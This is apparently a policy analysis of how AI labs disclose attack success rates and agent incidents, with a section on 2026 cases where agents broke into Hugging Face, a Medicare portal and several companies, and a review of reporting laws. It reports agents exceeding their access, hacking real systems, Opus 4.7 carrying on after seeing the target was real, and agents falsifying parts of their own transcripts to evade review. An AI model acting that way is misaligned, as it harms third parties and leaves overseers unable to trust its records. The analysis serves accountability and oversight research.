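Frank disclosure can bring bad press and criticism from rivals. The Next Web based its headline about 133 million contractor chats without bioweapon filters on Anthropic's own risk report. VentureBeat could quote a rate of 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 but none for Gemini 3, because Google had not provided one. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing", according to Ding (2026) in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*.

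But VentureBeat and thezvi have also given Anthropic credit for its candour. Staying silent doesn't guarantee a lab good press either. VentureBeat's table also lists a first-attempt rate of 89% for GPT-5 beside 4.7% for Opus 4.5. The 89% came from outside testers, and VentureBeat reported that the rate fell below 1% within two weeks of patching.

Anthropic later published a 90.93% success rate for the new Shade attacker against Opus 5, which it would have been unlikely to do if headlines were its main fear. It led the shared benchmark, so publishing one alarming number was less risky for it than for a lab in fourth place. Fear of headlines plausibly keeps weaker labs quiet, but this is inferred from their silence.

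There is better evidence that good results help labs sell. Opus 4.5 came first on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark with a rate of 4.7%, against 12.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% for GPT-5.1. VentureBeat described the gap between Anthropic's own models as "a procurement factor that didn't exist six months ago". Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities, and they attribute much of the capability reporting to marketing. OpenAI funded the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath before launching o3, then used it to advertise the model. *The Benchmark Trap* reports that OpenAI and the benchmark's makers kept their partnership secret until o3 came out.

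Labs don't consistently publish the tests they win and drop the tests they lose, as they would if sales were their only motive. Anthropic retired a benchmark on which its models scored at or near the maximum, and OpenAI adopted one on which it trails. But OpenAI also retired its Search and Function-Calling test as saturated when GPT-5.6 Sol was still some way from a perfect score.

### Legal risk

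A specific claim is easier to use in court than a vague one, and a consumer protection agency, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, can more easily show that it was deceptive. Wan and colleagues suggest that reporting risks could expose companies to lawsuits from customers harmed by those risks. They found that only four of 13 companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and reported the results at release.

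The researchers inferred the link to lawsuits. Lawsuits can't fully explain what labs publish, because OpenAI and Anthropic have many business customers who could sue them and still publish more than most labs. The labs' own statements about legal risk are narrower. Anthropic's policy cites legal reasons only for withholding particular material from its risk reports and from the people who review those reports.

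Legal risk can also push companies towards disclosure. *No news is good news* models a manager who risks a lawsuit by concealing bad news, because the news may come out anyway. That risk can make buyers less suspicious of silence, since a company with bad news would have more reason to disclose it. This reasoning applies to an AI lab only if hiding a bad attack rate would get the lab into legal trouble.

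One proposed remedy is a safe harbour, which protects a company from some of the legal consequences of what it discloses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes a workshop whose participants thought safe harbours could encourage companies to report risks early enough for others to act. A safe harbour that also covered false statements would defeat the purpose, because buyers would have even less reason to believe the figures companies publish.

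Labs' terms of service can also restrict what others publish. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested only models with downloadable weights in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, partly because the terms for closed models may forbid adversarial testing. The benchmark therefore covers none of the closed models behind most commercial agents.

### Attackers and rivals

Security is a good reason to withhold some information. Maple and colleagues keep their attack prompts, templates and code private because publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models on the test. They still publish a grade for each of the eight models and how far its safety score fell under attack, and authorised reviewers can see the withheld material.

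They also held back each model's results by type of harm, because they had only 24 starting prompts per type and their automatic grader made too many mistakes for them to give proper margins of error. They plan to publish these results once they can. Labs are usually less careful with their own attack rates, which they often publish with no margin of error.

Publishing flaws in a particular product requires more caution. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) discusses a model of software disclosure in which an update protects only the customers who install it, while attackers can use the disclosure to work out the flaw. That risk justifies delaying the details of a new attack. It is a poor argument for hiding an overall success rate, which attackers might use to choose a product to try first but not to work out how to break it.

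Labs may also worry about what they reveal to each other. Ding models a lab that has evidence of a danger and must decide whether to warn the public. A warning lets defenders fix the problem, but a rival may take it as a sign of progress and speed up its own research. The lab warns if the cost of preparing the warning is below

*b* − *K* × *x*

Here *b* is the lab's benefit from warning, *K* is its loss if the rival speeds up, and *x* is the chance that the rival does. *K* is larger for more advanced labs, so the most advanced labs withhold warnings most often. In Grossman's model, by contrast, the best seller has the most to gain by disclosing.

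Rewarding labs for warnings can make a rival more likely to speed up after a warning. Suppose 60% of the labs with evidence are advanced, *K* is 3 for them and 1 for the others, and reporting costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. Suppose too that the rival gains from speeding up only if more than half of all warnings come from advanced labs. Under Ding's equations, when *b* is 3.5, 24% of these labs warn and the rival speeds up after half of the warnings. If a subsidy raises *b* to 5.25, 36% of the labs warn, but the rival speeds up after 75% of the warnings. These numbers are only an illustration, and Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the Mythos warning changed OpenAI's release schedule. The model also applies better to warnings about dangerous capabilities than to attack rates, from which a rival learns much less about a lab's research.

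### Deadlines and customers

Limited staff time could plausibly explain why a lab tests less, but it is a weaker reason for hiding results. Once a lab has made 8,000 attempts against a coding agent, adding the success rate to a table takes very little work. Deadlines may explain why some figures came out late, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red results for GPT-5.6, although OpenAI did not cite a lack of time.

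Customers seem to influence what labs measure. When Anthropic dropped its direct injection test, it argued that indirect attacks matter more to businesses. VentureBeat advises security teams to ask vendors for success rates after 50 and 200 attempts, and a large customer could refuse to buy without them. But a vendor can share these figures privately, as some agent makers may already do. If the biggest customers get them privately, they have less reason to press for publication.

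### Whether to require disclosure

Supporters of voluntary disclosure can argue that tests change too fast to be written into law. A law passed in 2025 that required Gray Swan's older benchmark would have been collecting near-perfect scores for Claude by mid-2026. Lawmakers can avoid this by specifying what information labs must report instead of which test they must run, so that a lab could change its test every month and still comply. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that every report on attack testing state its threat model, the limits on the attacker and the definition of success, even if the attacks stay secret.

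A more serious objection is that labs may not look as hard for problems if they must publish whatever they find. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to disclose the results. A lab could similarly stop at 10 attempts per scenario instead of 200. A regulator can require the test as well as the result, but it must then decide how much testing is enough, which brings back the problem of outdated rules.

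Developers may also be more willing to host outside assessors within their labs if nothing becomes public, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes. They would then face no public pressure to fix what the assessors found, and buyers would learn nothing from the assessment.

A pass mark is one possible compromise. *Coarse Grades* argues that certifiers can sometimes inform the public better by publishing only a pass or a fail, because mediocre sellers are then more willing to take part. In the five-lab example with a disclosure cost worth 12 points, the lab at 30% did not disclose its rate. If labs could instead earn a certificate for any rate up to 30%, that lab would take part, because buyers would assign it the average of the four passing labs, 15.5%. But buyers could no longer tell it from the lab at 2%, so a security chief choosing among the leading products would be worse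 off.

The main argument for mandating disclosure is that labs can benefit from silence when readers aren't suspicious enough of it. VoxEU, drawing on the experiment by Jin and colleagues, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". A regulator could do some of this cheaply by listing which labs have published a given figure and which have not. Restaurants are a precedent for a mandate because, according to Dranove and Jin, they usually didn't show customers their hygiene reports until regulation forced them to.

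A mandate would also put labs on an equal footing, so a frank lab would no longer be the only one with a bad number in the press. This works only if the labs' numbers are comparable. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) draws on decades of work in corporate sustainability reporting to argue for standard formats, consistent methods and a predictable schedule. Both writers have a stake in the idea, because Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has published its own disclosure recommendations and is also a client of Allison-Hope's. Still, the spring 2026 figures from four labs would have been just as hard to compare if a law had merely required the labs to publish them.

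Companies can also game a required figure. Dranove and Jin cite research suggesting that hospital report cards led some providers to avoid the sickest patients, which improves a hospital's score without improving its care. They also warn that firms may invest in the qualities they must report and neglect the rest. A lab could likewise train for the required benchmark while its browser agent got worse. Chae and colleagues discuss a related practice, "safetywashing", in which organisations satisfy formal measures that do little for safety.

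Outside testers can help if they don't depend on the companies they test. Bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate them, which gives the agencies a motive to rate them generously. Smog inspectors can win business by passing cars that should fail, so many local motor vehicle departments send anonymous customers to check on them. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* similarly proposes random audits of the evidence behind published AI research. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of 12 companies had committed to letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression.

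Mandates are hard to pass in any industry because the costs fall on a few sellers who fight them, while each of the millions of buyers gains only a little. Dranove and Jin observe that public disasters have often overcome this resistance. The US food and drug law of 1906 followed exposés of the meatpacking and patent medicine industries.

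## How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026 the public learned of four cases in which AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers while a lab was training or testing the agents. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face and, separately, into an Australian government portal. Anthropic's Claude models got into the systems of three organisations, and Google's Gemini models got into the systems of three companies.

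After Hugging Face reported its break-in, OpenAI admitted that its models were responsible, which prompted Anthropic to search old test records. Anthropic found breaches in tests run by a company that also tested Gemini, and Google learned of its own case within days. OpenAI found the Australian breach when it searched its own past runs. If Hugging Face had missed the attack, the other three cases might still be unknown.

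### Hugging Face

OpenAI had warnings weeks before the attack. In May, agents in its training runs began leaving messages for one another in an internal software service, which OpenAI had not intended. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an internal team noticed this activity and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June, a security alert led on-call staff to a hacking test called ExploitGym, but they advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the internal service crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They repaired the service, reported a flaw to its developer, and resumed hacking tests on 7 July.

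Agents were back on the internet the next day. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, the company had told law enforcement but did not know which model the attacker was using. Staff had reconstructed the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code, so staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines.

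On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data. Two days later an alert flagged odd activity in OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it on 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own models were probably responsible, and told the public the next day.

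The two companies' first accounts did not match. OpenAI described stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, while Hugging Face said the attack began with a malicious dataset, which The Record called a materially different path. OpenAI's August report includes both elements. OpenAI had also added dated updates in late July, including one disclosing that the agents had used four accounts on four other services. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that changes like these don't show that public reporting failed, because a dated correction preserves a record of what a company knew and when. That seems right and is a good reason to publish early.

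On 26 August, OpenAI wrote in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In its summary, published the same day, it wrote "should have", so the publication dates don't explain the discrepancy. The difference would matter to a regulator trying to establish whether the company was negligent.

### What the outside investigators could check

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt examined the agents' behaviour for METR and Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses their terms unusually openly. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

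OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, slightly longer than Fortune reported, but nearly all the transcripts the researchers read date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned fixes. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The researchers state that no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

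Within those limits, they found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. In July, OpenAI had written that the models broke in to get test solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many had already found the right answers but wrongly expected the program to check how they had got them as well. OpenAI's August summary gives a similar explanation, so the public account of the motive had improved by then.

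After the researchers complained in a private draft that their data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a fuller set. They then had about 1,300 transcripts. This was far too many to read, so they relied for much of the analysis on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking it was not part of their job. Several of its most reassuring claims therefore rest on OpenAI's word. One is that the company's current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach if it had been running. OpenAI also had the security firm CrowdStrike validate key findings, but it had hired CrowdStrike to assist its lawyers.

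A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* blamed OpenAI for "demanding these extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets after a plane crash, by law if necessary. A legal right of access would also remove a pressure that Wijk and colleagues admit to. They knew that a harsh report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

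### Claude and the three organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the company's search of its old test runs. Anthropic began the search and stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. By the next day, it had identified three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April.

In each case Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a mock network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment. Claude attacked real systems as if they were part of the exercise.

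The incidents involved three models. Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, and carried on after recognising in its written reasoning that the system was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it in about an hour. The model then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged that this model, the newest of the three, stopped, but accepts that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

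Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. It was able to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. It was also discussing an outside review with METR, which would have access to all the transcripts. In a later post, the company still described that review as planned.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to train the model to behave as intended. The misconfigured test supports this view, but Opus 4.7's decision to continue counts against it, and Anthropic itself says that how far Mythos 5 went fell short of ideal behaviour. The distinction matters to customers because a lab can fix a test environment in a day, while the model may already be in their products. Anthropic promised to publish one lightly redacted transcript, from the Mythos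 5 case, and withheld the others to protect the organisations affected. Outsiders therefore depend mainly on the METR review to test Anthropic's reading of the other two cases.

### The Medicare portal

The best record of the Australian case is the almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November, after a senator asked for them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses them to reconstruct the timeline.

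Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was doing an ordinary research task, not a hacking test, but it ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

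OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a search covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, about a "security vulnerability". It used an address where the public reports flaws, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. OpenAI wrote that its model had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file, and that the company had found no sign of access to patient records or personal information. It offered to brief the agency and supply evidence.

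This was an incident as well as a vulnerability in the portal, and the channel OpenAI chose probably slowed the response. Services Australia's staff treated the email as a report of a possible flaw and took until 15 September to confirm it. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

The government made the breach public on 24 September. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the late disclosure. It also reports that three other government systems were potentially compromised. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious. The criticism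 of OpenAI in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) also came from Albanese.

OpenAI was responsible for only part of the delay. Two weeks passed between the email and the announcement, and the documents show that government staff worried OpenAI would make the announcement before they were ready.

### Gemini and the three companies

Gemini's intrusions happened in May, during a test that Irregular ran. Google learned of them at the end of July and decided they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The public found out in mid-September from the Wall Street Journal, and Google then confirmed the details.

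Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, attributes the breaches to an apparently misconfigured test and writes that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information from the companies. According to Free Press Journal's *Gemini Autonomously Hacked Three Real Companies During Google's Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google said the three companies had been informed and that it had revised its testing procedures.

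Irregular began its own investigation after Anthropic contacted it on 27 July. Google heard about Gemini only days later, so that investigation probably uncovered both labs' cases. The two labs had much the same kind of accident with the same contractor and learned of it within about a week of each other. One published a detailed account six days after finding its incidents, while the other said nothing in public for about seven weeks.

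### How long each notice took

The table counts from the day the lab found the breach, or from the latest day by which it must have known.

| Case | From breach to discovery | From discovery to telling those affected | From discovery to public notice | Authorities | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 2 days | Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July | METR and Redwood Research, on OpenAI's terms |
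| Claude, three organisations | Up to about 3 months | 3 days (two of three reached) | 6 days | None mentioned in Anthropic's report | METR review planned |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days | At least 43 days, by the government | Told through the affected agency | Government agencies |
| Gemini, three companies | 2 to 3 months | Date unknown | About 7 weeks, through the press | Unknown | None known |

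The figure of two days for OpenAI in the Hugging Face case is counted from the alert of 19 July. Counted from late May, when an internal team saw agents using the internet against the rules, it would be eight weeks. On 26 May, agents were already using strangers' exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack, but it was still unauthorised use of another company's service. If a reporting deadline ran "from discovery", a lab could easily dispute what it had discovered and when.

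OpenAI took one day to tell Hugging Face and at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. Hugging Face was already investigating and had found an OpenAI server name, so OpenAI's role was likely to come out anyway, while Services Australia had no investigation under way. Anthropic acted quickly even though the victims in its case knew nothing, but it did so in a week when OpenAI's breach was getting widespread attention.

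### What the system cards had told readers

Buyers could learn from the system cards of early summer that the models were good at hacking. Anthropic's June card for Mythos 5, for example, included results from two benchmarks of how well a model finds new vulnerabilities. The card could not mention the April breaches because Anthropic had not found them yet. Neither benchmark measures what a model does when a test accidentally connects it to a real company.

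OpenAI had less of an excuse for disclosing late, because it published its GPT-5.6 card on 9 July, four days after staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. According to Fortune, OpenAI first disclosed the agents' message board on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference, so anyone who chose GPT-5.6 Sol at launch didn't know about it. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the messages. That may well be true, but it would mean that the people best placed to tell buyers about the behaviour didn't know about it either.

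Even better-written system cards would not cover models that are never released. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was never going to be released, so it would never have had a system card, and neither would one of the three Claude models. OpenAI now promises to run alignment tests on internal models too, which is worthwhile, but the promise doesn't cover publishing the results.

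Later system cards show that labs changed how they test. Anthropic, for example, left classifiers on during outside tests for its September card for Claude Fable 5.1. This makes a test safer to run, but it provides less information about how the model behaves without classifiers, and that behavior caused the trouble in April.

OpenAI has built a test that would suit a system card. It measures how often a model attacks the computers around it while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI found that this rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A buyer would also need the two rates themselves, because a hundredth of a high rate could still be too high for an agent with access to a company's network.

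### The labs' reasons and their critics

An unfinished investigation is a good reason to leave details out of a warning, but a weak reason not to warn the victim at all. A search through billions of runs will produce false alarms, and a lab that passed on every one would waste the recipients' time. But OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach after one day, labelled the findings preliminary and corrected them later. It could have sent Services Australia a similar preliminary warning in August.

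For at least 29 days, OpenAI knew of a way into a government portal while the people who could close it did not. An open flaw is a good reason to delay a public announcement, as the Australian government wanted, but not to delay telling the portal's owner.

The labs also point out that these models ran with reduced safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both measure a model's full hacking ability by switching off protections that customers' versions have. Anthropic says those protections would have blocked what Claude did. This argument should reassure a security chief buying the finished product, but it doesn't help Hugging Face, which was attacked by a model with reduced safeguards. The Medicare case weakens the argument further, because that agent wasn't taking a hacking test and nobody had asked it to break into anything.

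A lab sees only its own agent's side of a breach, so it may not know how much harm was done. The victim has the server logs and knows which files were sensitive, but it can't judge the harm until it is told about the breach. The claim that little harm was done fits the Gemini case if the reports that no information was taken are right. OpenAI made a similar point in its email to Services Australia. Albanese called that episode unacceptable even though OpenAI had found no sign of access to patient records.

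Even a harmless breach is evidence about how a model behaves, so the research model that stopped and Opus 4.7, which didn't, would be worth knowing about even if neither had touched any data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such events systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers doing or at least reviewing the work. Labs would then not decide for themselves, case by case, whether an incident was serious enough to disclose.

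### The incidents nobody has reported

Self-reporting produced much useful information in 2026. Without it, the two organisations that Anthropic reached might never have known that Claude had been in their systems, and outsiders would not have OpenAI's day-by-day chronology. But the labs reported most fully after a victim or a competitor had gone public. It is harder to judge how a lab behaves without outside scrutiny, and the Gemini case is the closest thing to a test.

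These four are not the only incidents. Meta has also said that one of its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, though these were not necessarily break-ins.

Estimating the total from the known cases would be a mistake. They came to light through one chain of events, so they are closer to a single lucky find than to four independent ones. Even within one lab's search, the count depends on how good the search was. If a search finds *k* incidents, and these are a share *r* of those that exist, the expected total is about *k* ÷ *r*. For Anthropic's three, that is between three and four if *r* is 90%, but ten if *r* is 30%. Anthropic's report gives no estimate of *r*. It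 is also unclear what to count, since its three incidents involved six test runs, four of them against the same organisation.

Another difficulty with searching transcripts for misconduct is that the agents may have altered them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how to falsify their own records, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated were falsified in places, though all the falsification they saw was small in scale. Labs therefore need separate network logs to check transcripts against.

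The known cases also can't show which lab is safest. OpenAI has two of the four, but it also searched billions of runs and had an intruder's trail to follow. A lab that has announced nothing may never have searched. Buyers who judge safety by the number of admitted incidents would penalise the labs that searched.

All four cases happened in a lab's own training or testing, where the lab keeps records it can review later. They reveal very little about agents that customers run on their own systems. If one of those agents got into another company's network, the customer might hold the only full record of it and might not know to check it.

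## What the law requires labs to report

OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach two days after an internal alert, but US law may not have required it to tell anyone. In July 2026, California was the only US state with a reporting rule in force, and the breach may not have met its definition of a reportable incident. The European Union's rule is broader but vague about how serious an incident has to be before a lab must report it.

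In July 2025, only China and the EU required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed a reporting law that September, New York finalized the text of its own in March 2026, and Illinois followed that summer. Lawmakers in all three states were mainly worried about catastrophes, so the laws barely cover prompt injection.

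### The three state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers "frontier developers", defined as those that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, which had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have the heaviest duties. Smaller ones must also report incidents, but the penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers.

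A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. In the report, the developer summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and states how far outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

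Other documents go only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. These are incident reports and, normally every three months, summaries of the catastrophic risk from the developer using its own models internally.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A developer must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

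- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

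The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition but set a much shorter deadline. The final New York bill, published by the New York State Senate (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has occurred or learn enough to reasonably believe that it has. The second trigger makes it harder for a lab to delay a report by prolonging its investigation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses only the "reasonable belief" trigger.

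New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. California's has no such limit, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York also created an office that can write new rules, including extra reporting and publication requirements, while a California state department can only recommend new definitions to the legislature. The New York office is in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

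| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, if the model has a link to New York | Same thresholds as California | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
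| Published | Framework and transparency reports | Framework and transparency reports | The same, plus redacted audit reports | Under the code, summaries where needed |
| Authority only | Incident reports, internal-use risk summaries | Same | Same | Incident reports, full model reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of yearly sales |

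For a lab with $10 billion in revenue, the largest single penalty in California is $1 million, while the EU's maximum is $300 million. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so a hacked company or a disappointed buyer cannot.

The state laws allow fines for large developers that break their own frameworks. If a lab wrote a maximum attack rate into its framework, that limit might become enforceable. But the laws don't require labs to set one, and OpenAI's framework doesn't track prompt injection.

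### Audits in Illinois

Under the Illinois law, every large developer must hire an independent auditor once a year from January 2028. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Auditors can read unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer may make them do so on its premises and may restrict their notes. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

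The audit covers the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and false statements. The auditor has to check whether the lab followed its own procedures for identifying and responding to incidents, but not whether it reported every incident, because incident reporting falls under a different section. The auditor also doesn't have to repeat any of the lab's tests.

California nearly adopted audits as well. Its lawmakers drew on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which recommended "trust but verify". An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version of SB 53 that would have required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, a delay intended to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't require audits. Large developers need only describe how they use third parties and how far outside evaluators were involved.

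### The Hugging Face breach under state law

In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026), Arnold and Llerena applied the shared definition to the breach soon after it became public. Three of the four categories require harm that did not occur. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining category covers deception and has three conditions.

One condition is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena thought this was arguable, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. The case that this condition was met became stronger in August, when Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had researched how to falsify their own records and had altered parts of some transcripts.

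The deception must also have happened outside a test designed to elicit it. This condition is probably met. The agents were taking a hacking test, ExploitGym, but as far as Arnold and Llerena know, nobody designed it to provoke an attack on a real company.

The breach must also have demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is the hardest condition to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that an incident with little financial harm and no injuries falls far short of the mass harm in the definition. A regulator could answer that the agents evaded their developer's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, both of which the law lists as ways a catastrophe could happen. But the relevant risk is of 50 casualties or a $1 billion loss, and OpenAI could reasonably argue that the breach was little evidence of that. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report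 it in California, though a court might disagree.

OpenAI linked its models to the attack on 20 July. If the breach did qualify, California's deadline, counting from that date, would have been 4 August. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July. OpenAI published its notice on 21 July, before either date.

A deadline would have mattered more in the Medicare case, if that breach had qualified. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, so a 72-hour rule would have required a report by 15 August, and California's rule would have required one by 27 August. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency on 10 September. Even a report filed on time would have gone to a state office in the US, because none of the three laws requires a lab to tell the victim.

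The report can be very short. California's form asks for the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list many details the form leaves out, such as how hard the test environment was to escape, whether there had been similar incidents before and how quickly the company alerted the people affected. A report could have omitted OpenAI's early warnings in May and June and still been legally complete.

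Prompt injection fits the definition even less. If a stranger's email made an agent forward a company's payroll file, nobody would be injured and the model would not have deceived its developer. The lab would not have to report the theft in any of the three states, even if the same email worked on hundreds of customers.

### The European rules

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must conduct and document adversarial tests of these models. The article, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, also requires them to report "relevant information about serious incidents" and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator.

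According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 73 Serious Incident Reporting Deployer Guide*, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death; serious damage to health, property, or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a violation of obligations that protect fundamental rights. This threshold is much lower than 50 casualties or $1 billion. A leaked payroll file might qualify if the leak violated those obligations. The customer whose agent leaked the file might separately have to notify a data protection authority.

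The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds deadlines for a first report. The version published in July 2025 gives labs two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Labs that sign the code also send the AI Office a report on each model's systemic risks. They have to publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce those risks.

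Commentators disagree about whether the Act required a report on the Hugging Face breach. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that the breach arguably falls outside the definition of a serious incident because it caused none of the listed harms. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but isn't binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

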